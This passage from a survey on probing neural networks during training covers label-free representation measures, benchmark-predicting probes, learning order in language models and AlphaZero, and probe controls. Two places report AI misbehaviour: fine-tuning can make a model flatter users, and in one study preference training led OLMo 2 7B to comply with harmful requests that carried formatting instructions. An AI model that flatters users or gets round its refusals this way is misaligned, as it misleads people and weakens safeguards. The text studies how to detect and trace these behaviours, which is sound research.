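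Even the 74.4% may overstate how much the network kept of what it learned on the first task. Features it learned for the second five classes probably help with the first five too, since both sets contain animals and vehicles. A probe on a network trained only on the second task would show how much of the score comes from this overlap. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only how useful the extractor still is for the first task.

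### Why self-supervised training needs a second measurement

A supervised network's loss at least concerns the labels the researcher cares about, but a self-supervised loss does not. It can reach its minimum without the network learning anything, whether the method compares two distorted copies of a picture or predicts the activations of a hidden part from those of a visible part. If the network gives the same output for every picture, the two copies always match, but a probe on that output does no better than guessing. Every practical method has some way to prevent this total collapse. It is harder to rule out a milder collapse, where the activations vary in only a few directions and lose distinctions that a later user would need.

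*LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the loss curves of these methods as uninterpretable. It also shows that long training can make the representation considerably worse, even with settings that have worked well before, so it matters when training stops. Kakati similarly found, as discussed in the previous section, that such a loss can keep falling while known properties become harder to read. But when *IdEst* followed a vision transformer during training with DINO, another self-supervised method, the loss fell while the accuracy of a tracking probe rose. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a falling loss alone whether the representation is getting better or worse.

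### Can a measure without labels replace the probe?

Probes need labels, and the usual reason for self-supervised training is that labels are scarce. Several groups have therefore looked for properties of the activations that predict a probe's accuracy without any labels. They usually report how well the measure ranks a set of networks, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of networks that the measure and the probe rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means the two agree on 90% of pairs.

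An early measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the activations use. It divides each singular value of the activation matrix (a measure of how far the activations extend in one direction) by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂, and so on. The score is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The score equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and d if it is spread evenly over d directions. It detects collapse, but a high value does not guarantee quality. Thilak and colleagues point out that a random network can score highly, and that a single linear layer can change the score by stretching or shrinking directions, without adding any information.

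Their own measure, LiDAR, tries to count only the directions that distinguish one picture from another. It takes, for example, 1,000 pictures and 50 distorted copies of each. Write Σ_b for the covariance of the average activations of different pictures, and Σ_w for the covariance among copies of the same picture, with a small constant added so that it has an inverse. LiDAR applies the exponential formula above to the eigenvalues of

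Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

A direction gets a large eigenvalue if different pictures vary along it much more than copies of one picture do. A direction that reflects only the distortions gets a small one. Thilak and colleagues compared both measures with the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet. They also tried a version of RankMe that uses distorted pictures, as LiDAR does. The table gives Kendall's τ:

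| Training method | RankMe | RankMe, distorted pictures | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, systematic search over settings | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, epoch 20 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| VICReg, epoch 100 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR usually agrees best with the probes, though the modified RankMe did better on I-JEPA with random settings. The two VICReg rows matter most for following a training run. LiDAR ranked the networks only moderately well at epoch 20, when stopping a bad run would save the most computation, and much better at epoch 100. Thilak and colleagues also report negative correlations in some cases, particularly for VICReg when they measured the wide output of the projector. In those cases, the network with the highest score would be a poor choice.

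*IdEst* needs only the activations, not distorted copies. It estimates their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that the data occupy. It connects n points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines between points that joins them all. The tree's total length grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d), where d is the dimension. For points on a curve of fixed length, the total soon levels off, so the exponent is 0 and d is 1, while for points on a flat sheet the exponent is 1/2, so d is 2.

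Across 33 pretrained image networks, lower intrinsic dimension went with higher probe accuracy (τ of about −0.6). In roughly four out of five pairs of networks, the one with the lower dimension had the higher accuracy. RankMe gives higher scores to representations that extend in many directions, while *IdEst* favors a low intrinsic dimension, but a representation can have both properties. For example, a helix extends in three directions, but one number is enough to locate a point on it.

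On ImageNet, *IdEst* took about 2 minutes for a ResNet-50, compared with 64.5 minutes for fitting a linear probe. During training, the estimate fell as probe accuracy rose for VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA, but it was not very informative in the first ten epochs. It also fits poorly for networks that learn from images paired with text. Using the estimate to choose settings gave mixed results. Among all the I-JEPA networks in the comparison, where probe accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 66.5%, using it to choose led to a network with 66.4%. Among VICReg networks that differed only in learning rate, where accuracy ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%, it led to one with 62.3%.

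Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg (2024), in *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, tested simpler measures over time. They saved a checkpoint every 20 epochs, compressed its activations to three dimensions and sorted the images into clusters, then sorted them again into twice as many. They expected the two groupings to agree more as the network learned to group similar pictures. For each training run, they correlated this agreement with the accuracy of a refitted linear probe. Without the untrained checkpoint, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.90 for SimCLR, 0.61 for a related method, MoCo-v2, and −0.71 for a third method, SimSiam.

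The correlation between probe accuracy and the entropy of the activations, a measure of how evenly they spread out, also changed sign. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.83 for SimCLR and 0.92 for SimSiam. Leaving out a single checkpoint could reverse the sign of a correlation. For SimCLR on CIFAR-100, the correlation between cluster separation and probe accuracy was 0.28 when Xu and colleagues included the untrained network and −0.78 when they left it out.

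Before using such a measure on a new method, a researcher therefore needs a probe and some labels to find out whether a higher or lower value means improvement. Label-free measures are most useful for quick comparisons among similar networks, once someone has checked them against probes. All these studies also judged the measures by how well they predict probe results for image classes, so a good correlation is little evidence that they predict results for other properties, such as an object's position or size.

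### Predicting what a language model can do

A language model's loss is an average over all the text it has to predict, so it can level off while the model's ability to solve particular kinds of problem still changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* uses a frozen probe to predict benchmark results without the model writing out its answers. Its experiments mainly used published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered each training question eight times to provide the probe's targets.

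The accuracy measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. On average across six benchmarks in mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge, predictions from the model's loss on each question scored 0.580, a linear probe scored 0.581, and a small transformer that reads the activations of every layer scored 0.789. So the activations contained information about success that the loss did not reveal, but a linear probe could not extract it. As with any strong non-linear probe, some of the transformer's score may come from computation it learned to do itself.

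A probe used for monitoring mainly has to be fast and keep working as training continues. One probe fitted at step 200,000 scored 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one. Evaluating a checkpoint with the probe took 3 minutes instead of 47. For a version of the model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, the probe was 232 times faster than the usual test.

A high AUROC does not ensure that the probe will detect when a model gets worse. To test this, the experimenters damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. At the higher noise level, the model's true average score fell by 0.205, from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe's prediction fell by only 0.060, from 0.516 to 0.456. The probe therefore missed more than two-thirds of the drop, yet its AUROC hardly changed, from 0.789 to 0.760. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks questions at one checkpoint,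 and a probe can rank them well by detecting which questions are hard for almost any model. It does not measure how well the probe tracks the average score, which is what someone watching a training run wants to follow.

### Tracking traits and tracing their source

Training a language model further on a narrower set of examples, called fine-tuning, can change its manner as well as its skills. It might start to flatter users, for instance, even though the loss on the new examples looks normal. Chen and colleagues, in work from Anthropic in 2025, introduced persona vectors to follow such changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. Starting from a plain description of a trait, an automatic procedure collects two groups of activations, one in which the trait is present and one in which it is not. The persona vector is the difference between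 their averages:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

The weighted sum v · h measures how strongly a set of activations h expresses the trait. This is a linear probe, obtained by subtraction instead of gradient descent. A developer can compare the average of v · h on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning to see whether the model has moved towards the trait. Developers can also suppress the trait without retraining by subtracting a multiple of v from the activations. They have to name the trait in advance, and if they keep the same v throughout, it is a frozen probe, so the network's encoding of the trait may drift away from it.

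In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri extended the idea to find which training examples had caused a change. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the same open series, before and after direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt to prefer the one marked as accepted over the one marked as rejected. Before this stage, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own but often complied if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

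They took 150 requests of this kind that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one complied with. For each, they ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations of the refusal from those of the compliant answer. They used the mean of these differences as the probe. They then computed the same difference for every training pair, accepted answer minus rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by its cosine similarity to the probe. The top-ranked pairs tended to involve offensive or explicit requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused.

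To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri changed the training data and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers to 120 new prompts by 63%, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, following instructions and excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, but made mathematics results slightly worse. The pairs had come from 20 language models, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84%. These retraining results are much stronger evidence than a correlation, because they show that the pairs the probe ranked highest contributed to the behaviour.

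The probe ranked the data better than two other methods, except when the fewest pairs were removed. One had another language model rate each answer's toxicity, and the other used gradients to estimate each pair's influence. Running the probe over the training set cost about $30, against $500 and $320 for the alternatives, but these figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find suitable requests, Goodfire generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, from both checkpoints. If each combination had its own 100 answers, Goodfire had to generate and score 3.2 million answers.

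Xiao and Aranguri knew which behaviour to look for because they had compared the two models' answers. They also tried to find unwanted changes that they did not know about in advance. To do this, they computed the similarity between random test prompts and random training pairs and grouped those with similar patterns. One group of prompts consisted of harmful requests that the model had begun to obey, even though the matching training pairs rewarded refusal. Other groups reflected harmless changes in formatting or longer greetings. They do not claim that this method alone would have found the original behaviour.

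## In what order do networks learn, according to probes?

Researchers can fit probes for many properties to the same checkpoints and compare when each score rises, which suggests the order in which the network learns those properties. The best-known results of this kind come from language models, and *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is one of the broadest early studies.

### Grammar, facts and reasoning in RoBERTa

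RoBERTa is a language model from 2019 that learns by filling in masked words. Liu and colleagues trained the base version, which has 125 million parameters, from scratch for one million steps on 205 GB of books, news, stories, web pages and Wikipedia articles. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps and more often at the start, and ran five sets of tests on each.

Only one of the five sets of tests uses trained probes. In that set, a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of all the layers' activations and predicts, for example, a word's part of speech or whether two words are grammatically linked. The other four sets add no parameters and rely on the model's own word predictions. One of them, BLiMP, tests grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle". The experimenters mask each word in turn and average the log probabilities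 the model gives to the masked words. The model passes if the grammatical sentence scores higher. In the tests of facts, the model fills in a blank, such as a person's occupation, and passes only if it ranks the right word first in its whole vocabulary.

| What the tests cover | Method | Share of training needed to reach 97% of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Trained linear probes | 20% |
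| Grammar | Sentence pairs (BLiMP) | 36% |
| Facts and common sense | Blanks and sentence comparisons | More than half, for most tests |
| Reasoning | Blanks with two to five choices | Little stable learning on most tests |

The reasoning results were erratic. When asked which of two objects is larger, RoBERTa did no better than guessing. On questions such as whether a chicken never, sometimes or always has horns, it scored best before training began. Its score on a test of opposites rose quickly, fell, and rose again near the end of training. These are older results from a small model. OLMo 3 7B, the model used for the benchmark predictions in the previous section, has 56 times as many parameters.

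Liu and colleagues write that 97% of the improvement in the grammar probes came within the first 20% of training, but they define the measure as a percentage of the highest score. If a probe scores 80% on the untrained network and 95% at its best, it reaches 97% of its best score at about 92%, when only 81% of the improvement has happened. A test of facts starts near zero, so it needs almost 97% of its improvement to reach the same threshold. This difference could exaggerate the gap between grammar and facts, and the choice of threshold can affect the order in general. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the common-sense comparisons were also slow, even though guessing gets about half the answers right on most of them.

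The two kinds of grammar test support each other because they are prone to different errors. A trained probe may itself learn part of the labelling, for instance by memorising which words are usually nouns. BLiMP involves no such training, but it can miss distinctions that the activations contain if the word predictions don't reflect them. Neither error easily explains why scores would rise early on both kinds of test. On irregular verb forms and two kinds of agreement, BLiMP scores reached the 97% mark about as fast as the trained probes or faster. Other BLiMP tests took longer, so the two methods' results match only partly.

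A pilot experiment showed why the probes had to be simple. Liu and colleagues tried probes with a hidden layer, and even on the untrained RoBERTa these scored much higher than linear probes, in some cases almost as high as at any point in training. When a probe's score starts that high, it can't rise much during training, whatever the network learns.

To see whether the order depended on the text, Liu and colleagues trained further copies on 12 GB each of Wikipedia, news or stories. The copies still learned grammar first. Results varied most on the tests of facts, where the copy trained on stories was especially slow to improve, perhaps because every sentence uses grammar but few mention any particular fact, and stories may mention hardly any of the facts tested. Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 GB made little difference to the final scores. Tripling the text again to 36 GB by adding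 news and stories made the model learn faster and reach better scores, so the variety of the text seems to matter more than the amount.

The loss barely reflected these differences. In a pilot run it began to level off at around 50,000 steps, while most tests of facts and common sense needed more than 500,000. Some practical tasks also benefited from the later training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 of the checkpoints, the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical reached 97% of its best value after 16% of pretraining. But working out what a pronoun refers to in sentences that require common sense took longer than any of the probe sets.

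### Do grammar and meaning develop together?

A year earlier, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) had reported a different pattern in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*. They trained ALBERT, a model whose layers all share the same weights, for one million steps and fitted linear probes to its eighth layer for four tasks. Two were syntactic (parts of speech and types of phrase). The other two were semantic, namely coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic roles (who did what to whom). All four curves had similar shapes, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that syntax and semantics develop simultaneously.

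*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) found an order instead. The team trained a RoBERTa model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and probed its checkpoints over the first 200 epochs. Scores on syntactic tasks reached their best after 30 to 60 epochs, while scores on semantic roles and named entities (labelling names as people, places and so on) kept improving.

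The choice of tasks can't fully explain the disagreement. Both groups probed parts of speech, phrases and semantic roles using labels from OntoNotes, yet the score for semantic roles kept rising in one study and declined slightly after its peak in the other. ALBERT's shared weights are not an obvious explanation either, because Chiang and colleagues report that their results also held for BERT and ELECTRA, two models with quite different designs.

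The probes are a more likely cause. Nikoulina and colleagues used a standard method called edge probing, while Chiang and colleagues adapted it to use a linear classifier. The ALBERT result also comes from a single layer. If information about semantic roles moved from the eighth layer to another, the score at the eighth would fall even though the network had lost nothing. Chiang and colleagues claim a decline only in particular layers.

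The training schedules also differed. Nikoulina and colleagues' model reached its best checkpoint after about 450 passes over its text. Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa made fewer than three passes over a far larger collection, and its grammar probes reached the 97% mark a little over halfway through the first pass. So "early in training" means after dozens of passes over the same articles in Nikoulina and colleagues' study, but before the end of the first pass in Liu and colleagues' study.

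The curves may also differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In ALBERT, syntactic scores stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, while semantic role scores peaked at about 150,000. Semantic roles therefore took somewhat longer there too, and the studies disagree mainly about what happened afterwards. Fitting both sets of probes to both sets of checkpoints would show how much of that disagreement comes from the probes.

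For facts, the choice of test does seem to explain the difference. Chiang and colleagues found that ALBERT's answers about facts such as capitals and native languages fluctuated during training, and that the last checkpoint did not always do best. They suggest that the model forgets facts that have not appeared recently in its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that these questions all came from one dataset, T-REx. RoBERTa's scores on T-REx also levelled off quickly, but its scores on other collections of facts kept rising.

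Chiang and colleagues also found an order among parts of speech when they measured how well ALBERT could reproduce the words of an unmasked sentence from its final activations. ALBERT learned to reproduce function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. It learned to predict masked words in a similar order, but more slowly and less accurately.

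### Does the order hold across languages?

The studies so far used English models, so the order they found may depend on the language. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained XLM-R, a model that learns from text in about 100 languages, for 1.5 million steps. At 39 checkpoints, they trained linear probes on the last layer to identify parts of speech, find which words depend on each other, name the type of dependency, and decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (inference).

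They recorded when each language reached 98% of its best score on each task. Every language reached that level for finding dependencies within 20,000 steps, just over 1% of training. Most took more than 100,000 steps for inference. Of the 13 languages with data for every task, 12 reached it for parts of speech and finding dependencies at about the same time, then for types of dependency, then for inference. This is good evidence that the order does not come from a peculiarity of English, though all 13 languages shared one network and one training run.

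The pattern was much less regular when Blevins and colleagues trained a probe on one language and tested it on another, which works only if the network encodes the property similarly in both. On average, this transfer reached the 98% mark after 115,000 steps for finding dependencies, 200,000 for parts of speech, 209,000 for types of dependency and 274,000 for inference. But only about 21% of individual language pairs followed the expected order, so the average order does little to predict when a given pair will come to share an encoding.

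### When the two kinds of test disagree

Trained probes and parameter-free tests mostly agreed in *Probing Across Time*, but they don't always. In *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022) compared the two methods on MultiBERT, a retrained BERT with published checkpoints, and T5, a model that generates text. Eight of their twelve tasks used linear classifiers trained on the activations, and the other four came from BLiMP.

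Classifier scores for word forms and sentence structure rose early and at about the same time. Scores for discourse tasks, such as putting sentences in order or choosing the right connecting word, rose slowly and stayed low. On MultiBERT, the BLiMP scores fluctuated for longer than those of similar classifier tasks, and one never became stable. Voloshina and colleagues suggest that BLiMP contains harder cases. On T5, BLiMP scores were close to zero because the scoring method was designed for models that fill in masked words. A low score on a parameter-free test can therefore mean that the test doesn't suit the model.

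Voloshina and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. These did as well as the classifiers trained on real labels at judging whether a paragraph is coherent and at detecting whether the subject carries a person marker, a task with one of the highest accuracies in the study. The shuffled labels probably worked as well because one answer was much more common than the other, so a classifier could score well by always giving it. High accuracy on such a task from the first checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the model learned the property early.

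The order in the two models looks similar to the order in children, who master person and number before the age of two and connected discourse years later. But some discourse scores barely exceeded the shuffled baseline, so it is hard to tell when the models learned discourse, or whether they did.

All the models in these studies have fewer than 300 million parameters, and most learn by filling in masked words. Blevins and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Choshen and others in which models learned grammar in a consistent order across sizes, random seeds and training objectives. That makes it more likely that larger models also learn grammar early, but it is not evidence about when they learn facts or reasoning.

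### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote, which may help explain why their activations reflect human categories. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts at every layer and at many points during one million training steps. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others were scores computed by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, such as those for king safety or the overall strength of a position.

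Each of the network's 20 blocks produces 16,384 activations. To predict a numerical concept c from the activations z, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights w and offset b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

Here N is the number of positions, usually 100,000, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so the probe reads only a small part of the layer. The score is

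r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value of the concept. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. Every checkpoint processed the same positions from human games. Otherwise the scores could have changed just because AlphaZero began to play different kinds of game.

Many concepts started to become more readable at about 32,000 steps, when the network's preferred opening moves were also changing fast. The r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, it was above 0.75 in the layers after the tenth. A second training run gave very similar results. The levelling off may be partly due to the training schedule, which cut the learning rate to a tenth at 100,000 steps and so made later updates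 smaller.

The network also learned to encode its opponent's options. A probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. Probes detected other concepts, such as Stockfish's general measure of threats, best in an early layer of the trained network and much less well in later ones. McGrath and colleagues think the network uses these concepts as intermediate steps and then discards them or encodes them non-linearly.

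The difference in the two sides' piece counts shows how much a curve can depend on the type of probe. This difference is a weighted sum of the network's input, so an unrestricted linear probe could read it from the board. The sparse probe could recover the difference only after training, and did so better in deeper layers. Its curve therefore shows when the network gathered the information into a few activations, since the information was already linearly readable from the input.

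The study's best-known claim about order is that AlphaZero valued mainly material early in training, and that king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. McGrath and colleagues based this on how well the concepts predicted the network's own estimate of who would win, tracking the weight of each concept over training, rather than on probing activations. A concept can be readable inside the network long before it has much influence on that estimate, so this order need not match the order in which the probe scores rose.

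McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures, because Stockfish searches further ahead when a position is in the middle of an exchange, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them to some extent. An imperfect probe score can therefore mean that the network learned something slightly different from the concept in the labels.

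### Broad classes before narrow ones

Image classifiers appear to learn broad categories before narrow ones. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several networks to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They grouped each network's answers into artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80), so that mistaking one breed of dog for another still counted as correct. This work mostly measures the networks' own answers, with probes as a supplement.

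Three broad groups are easier to tell apart than 1,000 classes, so some early success is guaranteed. To control for this, Malashin and colleagues also sorted the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs for the meaningful groups and after 64 for the random ones. The number and size of the groups therefore can't explain the difference. Classes with related meanings tend to look alike, and the most likely explanation is that the network learns their shared visual features sooner because it encounters them more often. The effect also appeared with smaller photographs and when a pretrained language model learned to classify text.

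Malashin and colleagues fitted linear probes to several ResNet-50 checkpoints and found that deeper layers gave better accuracy for both broad and narrow classes. For the broad classes, no intermediate layer came close to the deepest. These results count against the idea that the broad groups came first because the early layers of an image network, which often settle before the later ones, are enough to tell animals from artefacts.

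### Settling is not the same as becoming readable

The evidence that early layers settle first comes from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*. Their method compares two sets of activations without labels. It runs the same inputs through two layers, or through one layer at two moments of training, and keeps the main directions of variation in each, enough to cover 99% of the variance. It then looks for weighted sums of the first set that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the second. This gives a series of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on, and the similarity is their average:

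ρ̄ = (1/m) Σ ρᵢ

where m is the number of directions in the smaller set. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer during training with its final state in two networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Layers near the input generally came close to their final state first, although the very top layers were an exception. The order may not hold in every network. In Sharon and Dar's much longer runs with the Adam optimizer, for example, a ResNet's first layer was still changing after the network had fitted all its training images.

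SVCCA measures how far a layer is from its final state, whereas a refitted probe measures how readable a property is in the layer now. A first layer whose random weights never change matches its final state from the start, though it has learned nothing. A property can also become readable in a layer that keeps changing for most of the run. In XLM-R, probes on the last layer reached 98% of their best score for finding dependencies in the first 20,000 training steps, while the model's word predictions kept improving until the end of training.

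If a layer's activations differ from their final state only by an invertible linear transformation, a refitted linear probe can undo the transformation and score as well as it will at the end of training. So a layer whose best possible probe score is still changing has not settled, though a steady score doesn't show that it has. This makes some of the language results hard to fit into a simple picture in which lower layers settle first. Blevins and colleagues found that XLM-R's last layer did well early on, but that lower layers kept improving and often overtook it, so the lower layers were still changing late in training. For dependency types, the best internal layer finished an average of 7.6 points ahead of the last.

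In ALBERT, too, the layers near the output started behind those near the input on parts of speech but improved quickly and overtook them. Since all of ALBERT's layers share the same weights, none can finish training before the others. Differences between their curves must come from the different inputs each layer receives.

The distinction matters in practice because Raghu and colleagues used their finding to save computation. In their method, Freeze Training, each layer stops updating after a fraction of the run equal to its relative depth, so the fifth of ten layers stops halfway through. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the computation needed for training and improved accuracy on new images. Once a layer and all the layers below it are frozen, its activations for a given input can't change, so freezing XLM-R's lower layers early would have prevented the late improvement that Blevins and colleagues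 measured there.

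## How much of a probe's score comes from something other than learning?

A probe's score can be high before the network has learned anything. In Alain and Bengio's digit-recognition network, random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. A score of 98% after training would therefore be poor evidence that training had achieved anything. The probe can also raise the score itself, because it has its own weights and trains on the correct answers.

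### Untrained networks

The numbers a and b from the first section, each +1 or −1, show why random layers can help. No linear probe can determine from a and b whether they are equal. But if one unit computes ReLU(a + b) and another computes ReLU(−a − b), their sum is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ. A probe can also detect equality by combining the outputs of a few units with random weights. The network produces many non-linear features and the probe picks out the useful ones, even though the network has not learned that equality matters.

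The same thing happens with language. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. The trained networks had learned tasks such as translating or predicting the next word. Zhang and Bowman fitted probes with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech, then repeated the fitting with 10% and 1% of the probes' training sentences. The word-only baseline gives every word its most common tag, regardless of context.

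| Share of the probe's training data | Word-only baseline (%) | Untrained network, first LSTM layer (%) | Best trained network (%) | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. An untrained LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours in a fixed, random way, so with enough examples a probe can identify the nearby words and memorise the tags that go with them. To test this, they fitted probes to predict the neighbouring words. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones, even though training had made the grammar easier to read.

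To measure learning, one should therefore look at the gain over the untrained baseline:

gain(t) = A(t) − A(0)

A(t) is the probe's score at training step t, and A(0) is its score on the same layer of the same network before the first step. Both scores must come from probes of the same form, trained on the same data. Even then, the size of the gain depends on the probe, as the table shows, so a gain of 3 points can't be interpreted without knowing how the probe was fit. Points also understate changes near the top of the scale. A rise from 93.8% to 97.0% is only 3.2 points, but it cuts the number of errors by about half.

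A network may have learned something even if its gain is zero. Zhang and Bowman trained some networks to reproduce their input sentence, and these scored below untrained networks when the probes were trained on all the data. When the probes were trained on only 1% of the data, the same networks scored above the untrained ones, so their training had produced something useful that the full-data comparison did not show.

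### How a probe can fit arbitrary labels

Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs could fit even random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many inputs are too many. Take N points in d dimensions and give each point one of two labels. There are 2^N ways to do this. If the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them happen to line up in a smaller space, the number of labellings that a linear classifier without an offset can reproduce perfectly is

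C(N, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k)

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives C(4, 2) = 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, out of 16 possible labellings. We can check this by drawing a line through the origin, calling one side positive and the other negative, and rotating the line a full turn. It passes over each point twice, and each of these eight passes changes one label, so the line produces eight labellings before it returns to the start.

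Many language models of BERT's generation have 768 activations per word. The probe's offset acts as one more dimension, so d is 769. With N = 1,538 points, the sum runs over the first 769 of the 1,538 values that binom(1537, k) can take. These values are symmetrical, so the first 769 add up to half the total, and C is half of 2^1538. A linear probe can therefore fit 1,538 randomly labelled points without error half the time. Its success rate drops sharply around this number, from about 99.99% with 1,400 points to about 0.005% with 1,700.

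The early layers of Inception v3 have more activations than ImageNet has training images, so a probe on all of them could fit any labels. Alain and Bengio kept only 1,000 activations per layer, which is too few for a probe to do this.

Cover's count concerns accuracy on the points that the probe was fitted to. If a coin toss decides each example's label, the probe's accuracy on new examples will be about 50% however well it memorised the old ones, so a held-out test removes this kind of error. The same reasoning limits what some controls can show. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probed seven current language models for concepts such as ambition and envy. One of its controls randomises the labels in the probe's training data and then tests the probe on the true labels. With balanced classes, any probe should score about 50% on that test, whether or not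 it can memorise, so the control mainly detects mistakes in the procedure.

Their other checks are more informative. They wrote the texts in pairs with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without, so that a probe could not tell them apart by structure alone. A probe on the input layer, which receives only the last token, scored close to 50%. They also compressed the activations before fitting the probes, and probes with fewer than 80 weights still scored well.

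The geometry behind Cover's count also gives a way to measure separability without fitting a probe. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a language model 256 nested logical expressions to evaluate step by step. For each part of the expression, they split the 256 sets of activations by whether that part was true. They calculated N*, the number of random dimensions one must keep for the two groups to remain linearly separable, and defined capacity as 2/N*. For 256 unstructured points, N* is about 128 by Cover's count. A much smaller N* means the two groups are far apart in many directions.

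The capacity for each part rose sharply just before the model wrote that part's value and fell soon afterwards. It rose again, less strongly, when the model needed the value for the next step. Linear probes stayed accurate long after the first peak, so their accuracy did not distinguish a property that was prominent in the activations from one that had left only a trace. Chun and colleagues studied the model as it produced a single answer, but a probe's accuracy can level off during training for the same reason. Their measure describes only the 256 examples, whereas a held-out probe is tested on new ones.

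### Control tasks

A held-out test set does not protect against memorisation if the memorised items reappear in it. Almost every word in the test sentences also occurs in the training sentences. A probe that has learned that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun will tag new sentences fairly well, even if the activations encode nothing about grammar beyond the word's identity.

To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be a preposition. The tags occur about as often as in the real data, but a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

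selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with a word layer at the bottom and two LSTM layers above it. On the first LSTM layer they found:

| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
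| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

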